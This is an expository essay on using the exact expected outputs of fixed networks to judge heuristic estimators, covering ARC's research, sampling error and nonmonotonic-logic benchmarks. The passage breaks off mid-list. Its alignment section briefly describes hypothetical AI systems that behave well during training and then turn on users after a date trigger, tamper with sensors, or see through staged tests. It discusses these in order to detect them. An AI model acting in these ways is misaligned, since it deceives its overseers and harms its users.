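# Exact expectations of network outputs as ground truth for judging heuristic estimates

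## The expected output of a fixed computation and how it is estimated

The expected output of a computation is its average output over all possible inputs, with each input counted in proportion to its probability. Once a neural network is trained, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stop changing, so the network is a fixed function that always returns the same number for the same input. Its expected output therefore has a definite value, even if nobody can calculate it.

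Some researchers want to use this number as ground truth. Most of them work at or with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. They think a good explanation of a network should let someone predict its average output, and that comparing the prediction with the true average shows how good the prediction was. Logicians and computer scientists have been building formal theories of everyday reasoning since about 1980, but they had no such number to check their theories against and mostly relied on human intuition. How far the number can replace intuition as a check depends first on what the number is and how much computation it takes to approximate it.

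### Definition and conditions

Take a finite set of possible inputs, a probability p(x) for each input x, and a function f that turns each input into a number. The expected output is

E[f] = Σ p(x) · f(x),

where the sum runs over every input in the set. If all inputs are equally likely, this is the plain average: add up the outputs and divide by the number of inputs.

A boolean circuit, which combines bits through simple logical operations called gates, makes a convenient small case. Let z1, z2 and z3 be three fair bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half and independent of the others, and let

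C = (z1 AND z2) XOR (z2 AND z3).

AND returns 1 when both inputs are 1, and XOR returns 1 when exactly one is. There are only eight possible inputs, so a complete list is short.

| z1 | z2 | z3 | z1 AND z2 | z2 AND z3 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
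| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C equals 1 on two of the eight rows, so its expected output is 2/8. Because C returns only 0 or 1, its expected output is also the probability that it returns 1. Any probability is likewise the expected output of a function f that returns 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not.

For networks, Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* writes M for the architecture (the layout of the network) and θ for its weights, and defines the target as the average of M_θ(x) over all strings x of n random bits. This setup can also cover structured inputs such as photographs or sentences. To study how a classifier treats pictures of animals, for example, one can feed random bits to an image generator, pass its output to the classifier, and treat the two together as a single function of random bits.

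The number is unique only under certain conditions. The weights have to stay fixed. Much of the theory of neural networks holds the input still and averages over random weights, which describes a whole population of networks and no single member of it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, are careful to take the other average, over inputs, for one particular set of weights. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the simplest kind of layered network.)

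The distribution of inputs has to stay fixed too. If each input bit of the circuit above were 1 with probability 0.9, the expected output would be 0.162 instead of 0.25. People choose both the distribution and what to measure, and how meaningful the expected output is depends on those choices.

The output must be a number, but a language model outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) therefore pick a target token and measure how often the model produces it as the next token, using a function that returns 1 for the target and 0 for anything else. They also run the model at temperature 0, where it always outputs the token with the highest score, so the function contains no randomness. A model that does use random numbers can still have a definite average if we count those numbers as part of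 the input.

The expected output is defined only if the program halts. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts, but a general computer program may run forever on some input, leaving no output to average. When Alignment Research Center extends the idea to Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, it stops every run after a million steps. If there are infinitely many inputs, as with the Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs in much of this work, an integral replaces the sum, and it has to converge.

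### The cost of an exact answer

Listing every case worked for three bits because there were only eight. For n bits there are 2ⁿ cases, and each takes a separate run. A hundred bits would take about 10³⁰ runs, or some forty trillion years at a billion runs a second. Language models can have even more possible inputs. The small ones in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10⁴⁶ strings of just ten tokens.

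Some functions have a shortcut. If only the first ten bits affect the output, 1,024 runs are enough to compute the exact expected output, however many other bits there are. But there is good reason to think that no shortcut works for every function. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains problems that ask how many solutions a puzzle has, where checking any one proposed solution is quick. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Counting the inputs on which a circuit returns 1 is a standard example, and this count is 2ⁿ times the circuit's expected output. A fast method for computing exact expected outputs would therefore give a fast method for every problem in #P, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

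The difficulty extends to neural networks, because a network can compute the same function as a circuit. Networks are usually built from the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For two bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a AND b, and a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a XOR b. So a method that gave exact averages for every network would also give them for every circuit.

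Treating counting problems as expected values to be estimated is also useful. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* does this with classic problems such as #3-SAT, the problem of counting how many settings of some true-or-false variables satisfy a formula built from three-variable clauses.

#P-hardness is a statement about the worst case. It leaves open that a given network is easy, and it also leaves open that good approximations are cheap even where the exact value is out of reach. Wu and colleagues, who describe the exact calculation as typically intractable, compare the situation to a definite integral without a closed form, where a rapidly converging series may still come very close.

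### Sampling and its error

By far the most common approximation is sampling, also called Monte Carlo estimation. Draw N inputs at random from the stated distribution, run the program on each, and average the results. The estimate is correct on average, and its mean squared error (the average squared difference from the true value) is

variance of the output / N.

The variance of a sum of N independent draws is N times the variance of one draw, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the average has 1/N the variance of one draw. For the three-bit circuit, the variance of one draw is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so a hundred random runs give a mean squared error of about 0.0019, or a typical error of about 0.04. Halving the typical error requires four times as many runs.

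The formula does not include the number of possible inputs or anything about the program's internals, so sampling works just as well on a network nobody understands. It is a strong method, and ARC's researchers treat it as the standard that any other estimate has to meet.

Sampling estimates the probability of rare events poorly. Suppose the output is 1 with a tiny probability p and 0 otherwise. Sampling has a mean squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero has a squared error of p². Guessing zero is therefore better when p is below roughly 1/N, a threshold Wu and colleagues point out in their comparison of methods. Below that threshold, the sample almost always contains no event, so probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ both produce an estimate of 0, as Wu and Hilton note.

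Importance sampling improves on plain sampling, up to a point. It draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the event is much more common, and reweights the results to correct for the change. Wu and Hilton tested it on small language models for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, allowing each method about 65,000 runs of the model. It did better than their alternative, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates into its tail, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling still has to draw some input that triggers the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) covers the same range of probabilities and reports that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often draws no such input, so its estimate is again zero.

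The ground truth in experiments on networks also has sampling error. The exact expected output is not available, so the experiments score estimates against an average over a far larger sample than any method under test may use. Wu and colleagues drew 2³⁴ inputs, about 17 billion, which makes the error negligible for ordinary averages. Wu and Hilton drew 2³², about 4 billion. In a sample that size, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁵ occurs about 43,000 times, which is enough to estimate its probability precisely. At 10⁻⁹ the expected count is only about four, give or take two by chance, so the "true" probability at the rare end of their range is uncertain by about half its size. Outside experiments, even this reference value is unavailable because, as Parulekar and Liu observe, the ground truth for such rare outputs is what one is trying to find out.

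### Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

Sampling uses only the computation's inputs and outputs. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out to describe another way to estimate a quantity, which mathematicians use routinely but have no theory of. What they call a heuristic argument works step by step from the quantity's definition, much as a proof does, but it fills the gaps with default guesses and gives a best estimate without certainty. Someone who later notices a relevant fact can revise the estimate.

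The most important default guess is the presumption of independence. If you know nothing about how two events A and B are related, you estimate the probability of both as the product of their estimated probabilities. More generally, you estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y.

Their leading example concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, the probability of both is about 1/ln² N, which predicts about N/ln² N such pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. This correction raises the estimate, others lower it, and together the known corrections raise it by about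 30 percent. Presuming independence for x and x + 1 predicts just as many pairs, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of two consecutive numbers is always even. The initial calculation doesn't reveal this error, so a further argument is needed to overturn the presumption of independence.

To make the procedure formal, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy with a proof checker. A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ and returns a number,

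Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ),

its best guess at X in the light of those arguments. It always returns a number, even if it receives no arguments at all. It takes a set of arguments because a single one never closes the question in the way a valid proof does: when one person gives a reason for a high value and another a reason for a low value, the estimate has to combine the two. In ARC's later work a single π, usually called an explanation, describes the structure of the whole computation and serves as advice to the estimator.

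Read literally, the definition also includes sampling, since a program that ignores its arguments and averages a few thousand random runs counts as a heuristic estimator. Christiano and colleagues want to exclude such programs because a sample gives evidence that an average is high but doesn't explain why. ARC now calls the estimates it wants "mechanistic", meaning that they are deduced from the structure of the computation, but concedes that it has no formal definition of the word. Its central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) maintain that conjecture but report a counterexample to a stronger version, under which mechanistic estimates would always do strictly better.

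### The three-bit circuit again

Christiano and colleagues propose testing estimators on circuits, and they start with a crude estimator that treats the inputs to every gate as independent. It assigns each input bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1. If the two inputs of a gate have estimated probabilities a and b of being 1, it assigns ab to an AND gate and a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b to an XOR gate.

For C = (z1 AND z2) XOR (z2 AND z3), each AND gate gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The XOR gate then gets

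1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 6/16 = 3/8.

The true value, from the table, is 2/8. Both AND estimates are correct because z1 and z2 are independent, and so are z2 and z3. The error arises at the final XOR, where the estimate treats the two ANDs as independent even though both depend on z2. When one AND is 1, z2 must be 1, which makes the other AND more likely to be 1. The XOR of two 1s is 0, so the estimate is too high.

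The estimate can be corrected by accounting for z2, the bit that the two ANDs share. The probability that exactly one of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities minus twice the probability that both happen. Under the presumption of independence, the probability that both ANDs are 1 was estimated as 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But both are 1 only when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8, so the corrected estimate is 1/4 + 1/4 − 2/8 = 1/4, the true value. Splitting the problem on z2 gives the same answer. If z2 is 0, the output is 0, and if z2 is 1, the output is z1 XOR z3, which is 1 half the time, so the expected output is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The correction is exact here because there is no other dependence to account for. A larger circuit would have more dependences, and correcting for one would usually still leave an error.

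Published examples follow the same pattern. Christiano and colleagues draw a slightly bigger circuit in their paper, for which the crude estimator gives 30/64 and the true value is 2/8. Alignment Research Center uses (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3), for which the crude estimator gives 1/16 and the true value is 1/8, again because two gates share x2.

Averaging eight numbers doesn't require a heuristic, but larger circuits can have too many possible inputs to run them all. For a circuit with a hundred inputs and a thousand gates, a full list would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs, while the crude estimator needs only one small calculation per gate, or a thousand in total. Tracking how every pair of gates is related requires about a million entries, and relations among three or four gates at a time soon become too many to store. An explanation can specify which relations the estimator should track.

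Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to networks. Without running the network on any input, they start from the distribution of the inputs and approximate the distribution of the internal values layer by layer, using averages, covariances between pairs, and higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. For wide networks with random weights, this estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computation. Their guarantees do not cover trained networks, where particular higher-order relations can matter far more than they do in random ones.

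A heuristic estimator can also estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. Suppose we have an argument that a circuit returns 1 only when k apparently unrelated fair bits, computed somewhere inside it, are all 1. A reasonable estimator should return about 2⁻ᵏ, and given a second argument that two of those bits are nearly always equal, it should double its estimate. These estimates are quick to compute even for k = 256, whereas Christiano and colleagues estimate that sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ runs to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

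### Why alignment researchers want such estimates

Tiny probabilities matter in practice because a model that behaves well on every input its developers try may still do something disastrous on one input in a billion. Parulekar and Liu point out that with large-scale use, such events can become certain to happen eventually. The inputs can also change, because people who write "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, deliberately look for the rare bad cases and make them common.

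Alignment Research Center frames the problem as estimating an expected output. Let M be the model, and let C now be a second program that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of C(M(x)) over the inputs is the probability of catastrophe, which one could in principle train the model to reduce. Sampling doesn't help if no catastrophe appears in the sample. But suppose C returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. One can then estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results, which gives 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million runs, whereas direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸. The example assumes that the conditions are independent, which one would have to establish for a real network.

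Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* applies this to training. Ordinary training adjusts a model based on its results on sampled cases, so a dangerous event that never occurs in those cases has no effect on the model. Training against a mechanistic estimate could reduce the probability of an event that has never been observed. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives a further concern as a reason for the center's public contest in estimating expected outputs. Very capable systems may not be fooled by staged situations meant to tempt them into misbehaving, so even a huge number of test runs could show no misbehavior.

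The second use is to distinguish outputs that look the same but come about for different reasons. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC discussed an imaginary AI system that checks the date each day, behaves well before day 50, and then turns on its users. If training stops at day 40, the system behaves well throughout training. Xu proposes asking for an argument that explains why. That argument would have to include the step "the date check always came out the same way". On day 50 that step fails, so the explanation no longer applies, and an alarm can go off before anyone knows what the system is about to do. The same method might catch a system that has tampered with cameras and sensors so that every measurement looks fine.

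Filan objected that harmless new situations also break old patterns. A system that has only seen dates before 2024 will one day see 2024, and a military command facing its first mutiny has to think about something new without having any bad intent. Xu agreed that the objection was serious. Three years later, in June 2026, Michael Winer wrote in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the idea, known as mechanistic anomaly detection, into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the group had mostly set it aside while working on estimating averages.

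## Formal theories of reasoning judged by human intuition

The presumption of independence is one of many defaults people use when they reason. AI researchers who wrote logics for everyday defaults usually tested them by making up a small story, deciding what a sensible person would conclude from it, and checking whether the logic gave the same conclusion.

### Two logics for defaults

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. A logic that allows this is nonmonotonic. Morgan (2000), in *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, gives the example of Sarah, who dislikes crowds and wonders whether to go to the mall. It is ten o'clock on a Wednesday morning, so she expects the mall to be quiet. Then she remembers that it is discount day for seniors, so she expects a crowd. Then she remembers that the health department has just warned seniors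 to avoid crowds because of flu, so she expects it to be quiet after all. Her conclusion changes twice, although she only adds premises and never gives one up.

Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, adds rules of the form "if you believe A, and B is consistent with what you believe, then believe C". For example, if you believe Tweety is a bird, and nothing you believe rules out that Tweety flies, you conclude that Tweety flies. Applying the rules as far as they will go gives a set of beliefs called an extension. When rules conflict, there can be several extensions. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Nixon is both. Applying either rule blocks the other, so Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other.

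John McCarthy's circumscription, also from 1980, works with models, which are complete descriptions of situations in which all the premises are true. The user picks a property to make as rare as possible, usually "abnormal", and the logic considers only the minimal models. A model is minimal if no other model's set of abnormal things is a proper subset of its own. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

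### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, pointed out that logicians were studying the technical properties of nonmonotonic logics, while people with practical problems were using default rules informally and hoping the formal details would work out. Hardly anyone had written axioms for a practical problem and checked what followed from them. Hanks and McDermott chose a problem about time because people have strong intuitions about the right answer, so that "it will be clear whether the logics have succeeded or failed".

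The frame problem is the difficulty of specifying everything an event leaves unchanged. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, one cannot infer in classical logic that he is still awake unless an axiom states that eating breakfast does not put people to sleep. Describing a whole morning would take a huge number of such axioms. McCarthy had proposed using one general default instead, that facts stay true through an event unless something about the event is abnormal for that fact. One then circumscribes "abnormal", which means assuming as few abnormalities as the axioms allow.

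Hanks and McDermott applied this proposal to a man and a gun, with four axioms:

1. At the start, the man is alive.
2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If someone shoots the man with a loaded gun, he is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal for the fact that he is alive.
4. Any fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless the event is abnormal for that fact.

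Someone then loads the gun, waits a while, and shoots. Everybody expects the man to die, and this is easy to derive by working forward in time. Nothing makes loading abnormal, so afterwards the gun is loaded and he is still alive. Nothing makes waiting abnormal, so both remain true. Then the shot kills him, and the shooting is the only abnormality in this model.

But one can also work backward from the assumption that the shooting was not abnormal, so that the man survived it. By axiom 3, the gun was then not loaded at the time of the shooting. It was loaded before the wait, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal for the fact that the gun was loaded, meaning that the gun became unloaded while nothing was happening. This model also contains one abnormality and satisfies all four axioms.

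| | The man dies | The gun unloads itself |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The only abnormality | shooting ends his being alive | waiting ends the gun's being loaded |

No model has zero abnormalities, because then the gun would still be loaded at the shot, and axiom 3 makes such a shot abnormal. So neither list of abnormalities can be shortened, and both models are minimal. The circumscribed axioms imply only what is true in both models, so all we can conclude about the end of the story is that the man is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in default logic and in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to invent, and again when they changed how they represented time.

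The logics work exactly as their definitions require, with no contradiction or mistake in calculation. The only reason to call the result a failure is that people accept one of the two outcomes and find the other absurd.

McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, discusses a similar example by Vladimir Lifschitz, which shows even more clearly that the preference comes from outside the axioms. Someone tries to put block A onto block B, and then B onto block C. A block with something on top of it cannot move, so if the first action succeeds, the second fails. There are again two minimal models. In one, the first action succeeds and prevents the second. In the other, the first fails for no reason and the second succeeds. McCarthy wants to eliminate the second model because it "doesn't correspond to our expectations". But he notices that the axioms are symmetric, because swapping the two actions gives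 logically equivalent axioms. So no method that uses only their logical content can prefer one model to the other.

In the shooting story, people prefer the model in which the abnormality comes as late as possible, so an easy repair was to formalize that preference. Yoav Shoham built a logic around it, and Lifschitz extended circumscription to express it. Hanks and McDermott objected that the theorist first works out which conclusions are right "on completely separate grounds" and then looks for an axiom that yields them. They also noted an exception to the preference, which again comes from common sense. If several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

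Researchers proposed a long series of solutions to the problem. Baker and Ginsberg begin theirs, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, by admitting that it is hard to imagine what another response can contribute.

McDermott drew a broader conclusion in "A Critique of Pure Reason", an essay that circulated in 1986 and appeared in 1987. He had been a prominent advocate of logic in AI, but he now argued that this approach rested on the false assumption that a large part of thinking is deduction. He went through the available defenses of the approach, including the hope that nonmonotonic logic would cover whatever deduction could not, and found none good enough. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed, but thought McDermott was too quick to give up on writing down knowledge formally before programming it.

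McCarthy replied in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that his group had already produced two new formalisms that solved the shooting problem. He expected McDermott to come up with new difficult cases and the logicians to keep working on them. This is a fair reply, but the process it describes has no obvious end. A critic finds a story with an answer that everyone accepts, and the theorists change the logic until it gives that answer. Success on all the stories so far is weak evidence that the logic will handle the next one correctly.

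### When the intuitions conflict

This way of testing works only as long as people agree on the answers. In *A Clash of Intuitions* (1987), Touretzky, Horty and Thomason described disagreement in research on inheritance networks, which are diagrams that link individuals to classes and classes to properties, with exceptions. For example, elephants are gray, but royal elephants are elephants that are not gray. If Clyde is a royal elephant, he is not gray, because information about a narrower class overrides information about a wider one. Several researchers had defined precisely which conclusions such a network supports. Their definitions all gave the right conclusions for the standard examples but different conclusions for others.

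One dispute was over whether ambiguity about one conclusion should carry over to others that depend on it. Suppose we add to the Nixon example that pacifists are normally anti-military, that Nixon is a football fan, and that football fans are normally not anti-military. A cautious system draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. One version of it then ignores the rule about pacifists, which leaves the rule about football fans unopposed, and concludes that Nixon is not anti-military. But one could also argue that because Nixon might be a pacifist, he might be anti-military, so the system should draw no conclusion about that either.

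Another dispute was over what counts as a contradiction. In classical logic, "elephants are gray" and "elephants are not gray" can both be true if there are no elephants. Touretzky still treated the pair as inconsistent in his own system, arguing that it makes no sense to believe both about the typical elephant. The researchers also disagreed about whether a class must always share the properties of the class above it.

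The most instructive case concerns when one piece of information overrides another. Elephants are normally gray, but royal elephants are not. Suppose Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. Erik Sandewall argued that Clyde is clearly not gray, since African elephants are gray only because elephants in general are, and the fact about royal elephants overrides that. He proposed a rule that gives this result. Touretzky and colleagues then gave a different example with the same network structure. George is a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are normally men, men normally drink beer, and chaplains normally do not. By Sandewall's rule George does not drink beer, but most people are much less sure of this than they are that Clyde is not gray. Since the two networks have the same structure, no rule based on structure alone can match both intuitions.

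Touretzky and colleagues concluded that there may be no single best theory, just as there are alternative logics. They also supported Sandewall's suggestion that the field collect problematic networks in a catalog and compare theories by how they handle each one.

### Benchmark problems

Lifschitz made a list of this kind for nonmonotonic logic as a whole. He presented it at a workshop in 1988 to provide a standard for judging theories, according to *The Modal Logic Z Applied to Lifschitz's Benchmark Problems* (1993). The published version had 25 problems, each with the answer that researchers in the area generally accepted, and every future theory was supposed to give these answers. In the simplest problem, A and B are heavy blocks, heavy blocks are normally on this table, and A is not on it. The official answer is that B is on the table. For the problem about Quakers and Republicans, the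 official answer is to conclude nothing about people who are both.

Elio and Pelletier (1993) pointed out in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* that researchers justified their work by how well ordinary people reason by default, but had never studied how people do it and relied on their own intuitions instead. Elio and Pelletier gave the first four benchmarks to 80 psychology students as everyday stories. In one, electric drills are normally stored in the utility cabinet, the Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the question is where the Black & Decker drill is. The students wrote their own answers and were allowed to say "can't tell".

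Participants gave the official answer 58.5 percent of the time. Another 10 percent of answers had the object behave like the exception, 17.6 percent were "can't tell", and the rest were something else. The answers also depended on details of the story that should be irrelevant according to the logics. Some versions said only that the exceptional object was not in its usual place, while others said where it was. Some also listed things that the two objects had in common.

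| What the story said about the exception | Other shared features listed | Official answer | Same as the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| only that it was not in the usual place | no | 76.0% | 5.0% |
| only that it was not in the usual place | yes | 52.5% | 6.0% |
| where it was | no | 60.5% | 9.0% |
| where it was | yes | 45.0% | 19.5% |

The students were also less willing to apply a default to an object that was already an exception to another. If heavy blocks are normally on the table and normally red, and heavy block B is not red, they were less sure that B was on the table. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people expect something unusual in one way to be unusual in others. The official answers effectively depend on exceptions being independent, which the students did not always assume.

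The experiment was limited by its artificial stories and student subjects. The 41.5 percent of answers that differed from the official one were not necessarily worse, but they show that what people would conclude and what researchers in the field would conclude are different standards. A follow-up on inheritance networks, *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning*, found a similar mismatch. People passed properties along a chain of classes, at least to some extent, but did not treat negative information or narrower classes as the theories predicted.

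Pelletier and Elio turned this into a position on method in *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default* (1997), arguing that theories of default reasoning are motivated by human skill, yet the research makes no use of information about that skill. Ford (2005) quotes a later statement of theirs that nonmonotonic formalisms entered AI because ordinary people use default reasoning "so cleverly and effortlessly". If that is why anyone wants the theory, then it has to describe how people reason, and there is no further standard by which people in general could be wrong. Philosophers call this view psychologism. Most logicians have rejected it for deductive logic, where an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true and its conclusion false, whatever people think. Default reasoning has no equally accepted definition of validity to replace human judgment.

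### Whether frequencies could have been the standard

One could object that "Birds fly" seems to be a claim about birds, which can be tested by counting how many of them fly. Morgan argues that principles of nonmonotonic reasoning contain empirical assumptions and that people should test them like any other scientific generalization. The clash of intuitions also gives the objection some support. Touretzky and colleagues would settle George's case by the rate of beer drinking among marines. If that is much higher than the rate of abstention among chaplains, it is better to assume that George drinks. The shooting problem can be read in the same way. Guns rarely unload themselves during a short wait but quite often do over several years, so perhaps the intuitions about the story reflect how often this happens.

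Probability theory can also replace intuition in deciding whether some conclusions follow from their premises. The philosopher Ernest Adams, and later the computer scientist Judea Pearl, read "birds fly" to mean that the probability that something flies, given that it is a bird, is at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. A conclusion follows from a set of such statements, called defaults, if its probability must approach 1 as ε approaches 0, in every probability distribution that satisfies the defaults.

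Suppose that birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly, with each of these holding at least 1 − ε of the time. What about something that is both a penguin and a bird? By the definition of conditional probability,

P(flies | penguin and bird) ≤ P(flies | penguin) / P(bird | penguin) ≤ ε / (1 − ε).

If ε is 0.01, the probability that it flies is at most about 0.0101. So the principle that narrower classes override wider ones is a theorem here, whereas the inheritance theorists had to build it into their definitions.

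But many ordinary inferences do not follow on this reading. If red birds make up less than one percent of all birds, 99 percent of birds could fly even if no red bird does. So "red birds fly" does not follow from "birds fly", although almost everyone would infer it. To justify the inference, one has to assume that color is irrelevant unless something suggests otherwise, which again raises the question of which such assumptions are reasonable.

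The premises about Quakers and Republicans do not determine how many people in both groups are pacifists. Suppose 950 of 1,000 Quakers are pacifists, 95,000 of 100,000 Republicans are not, and 40 people are both Quakers and Republicans. All 40 could be pacifists, or none of them, without changing any of those figures. One could ask them, but the answer would be a new fact. Touretzky and colleagues make a similar point about George, observing that if marines are unusually heavy beer drinkers, one could add a direct link from marines to beer to the network. Adding such a fact changes the problem, so it does not settle what to conclude from the original network.

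Many of the stories also don't define a set of cases in which to count frequencies. How often a gun becomes unloaded while someone waits depends on the gun, the length of the wait and who is nearby, and the four axioms specify none of these. Doyle treats some defaults as preferences for making certain assumptions rather than as claims about frequency, to be judged by whether making those assumptions is rational given the agent's aims. For example, it is sensible to treat every gun as loaded even if most guns are not.

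The objection does weaken the contrast with neural networks. Facts sometimes bear on commonsense inference, and researchers could have scored their theories on large collections of real cases, such as where drills actually are. But the problems still differ in how much their statements determine. A circuit and a distribution over its inputs determine the circuit's expected output without any further facts about the world, whereas the axioms of the shooting problem do not determine how likely the man is to die.

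Intuition is still needed when frequencies are available, as Morgan's own argument shows. He invents a nonmonotonic logic in which any sentence that uses the vocabulary of the premises, and is not itself a premise, follows from them as long as there are not too many premises. From "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog is brown" it follows that the dog sat on the cat. He dismisses this logic because it allows arguments no rational person would accept. He writes that an acceptable logic has to allow most of the arguments that are rational by common sense and reject most of those that are not.

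### The test cases proposed in 2022

Work on heuristic arguments started from a similar standard. Christiano and colleagues described the presumption of independence as "defeasible" reasoning, the philosophical term for reasoning that further information can overturn. Their main open problem was to find a heuristic estimator that accepts "intuitively valid" arguments without accepting spurious ones.

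One proposal is to test estimators on a collection of examples, each consisting of a quantity X, an informal heuristic argument about X, and the value μ that the argument gives. For example, X could be the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, and the argument could be based on the density of primes. An estimator Ẽ accepts the informal argument if someone can write a formal version π of it for which Ẽ(X, π) = μ.

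By itself that would be easy to satisfy, since an estimator that believed every argument would pass. So the estimator must also reject bad arguments, and here the authors admit that they have no definition of "spurious". They use a substitute. For many examples, experts would be astonished if anything changed the estimate much. A large revision to the expected number of twin primes would be a major event in number theory, so an argument that produces one is probably spurious. The requirement is therefore that some formal version π exists such that

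Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ

for every set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ that contains π, even if an opponent has chosen the rest of the set to mislead.

How close an estimate must be to count as "≈" also depends on expert opinion. One example is SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. If we treat its outputs as independent and random, the probability that at least one 256-bit input gives all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. Arguments that change this figure by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptography. So the permitted error depends on a judgment about how far further valid arguments should be able to move the estimate.

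An example from number theory shows why such judgments are hard to avoid. The Cramér model treats the primes as a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x. It predicts many facts about primes well but still needs corrections. One could correct it by proving some property of the primes and then treating them as a random set with that property, but Christiano and colleagues point out that someone could then reach any conclusion by choosing the property to suit. Mathematicians can usually tell a natural correction from a contrived one, but nobody has a formal rule for doing so.

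The proposal has one protection that Lifschitz's list lacked. Anyone could pass a fixed set of examples by writing the answers into the estimator, so the authors planned to keep a large private set for testing. This helps show whether an estimator has captured something general, but the estimator would still have to match answers that come from arguments the authors find convincing.

They were aware of this weakness. To find out how widely heuristic arguments apply, they examined a random sample from Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find an argument convincing to themselves for more than 75 percent of the conjectures, and that a specialist could do so for more than 90 percent. But they warned readers not to take these figures too seriously. Without a formal definition of a heuristic argument, they could not reduce experimenter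 bias or check how often one can produce an equally convincing argument for something false.

Some of their requirements need no intuition about particular cases. For example, the estimate for the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of the estimates for each. An estimator that takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values anyone has proved possible breaks this rule. Given two unknown bits, it assigns 1/2 to each of the four possible combinations. These estimates add up to 2, when they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur. But coherence is a weak test. The story in which the gun unloads itself is also coherent, and Christiano and colleagues say that their list of desirable properties may not be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

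Their intuitions have better support than intuitions about George and beer. Mathematicians have compared heuristic predictions about primes with actual counts, and the standard estimate for twin primes seems to agree with those counts. The quantities in the test cases also have true values, while nobody in the inheritance debate could say the same of "what follows from the network". But the proposed test does not use those values. No one can count the twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, so the test credits the estimator for agreeing with the heuristic argument.

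### An argument for using the true value

For small circuits and heavily sampled networks, one can instead compare an estimate directly with the true value or a close approximation to it. The case for judging explanations in this way has four premises:

1. A fixed computation with a stated distribution of inputs has a true expected output.
2. Theories of commonsense inference had no such fact to answer to. In view of the objection from frequencies, this should be read as saying that the problems, as their authors stated them, did not determine an answer.
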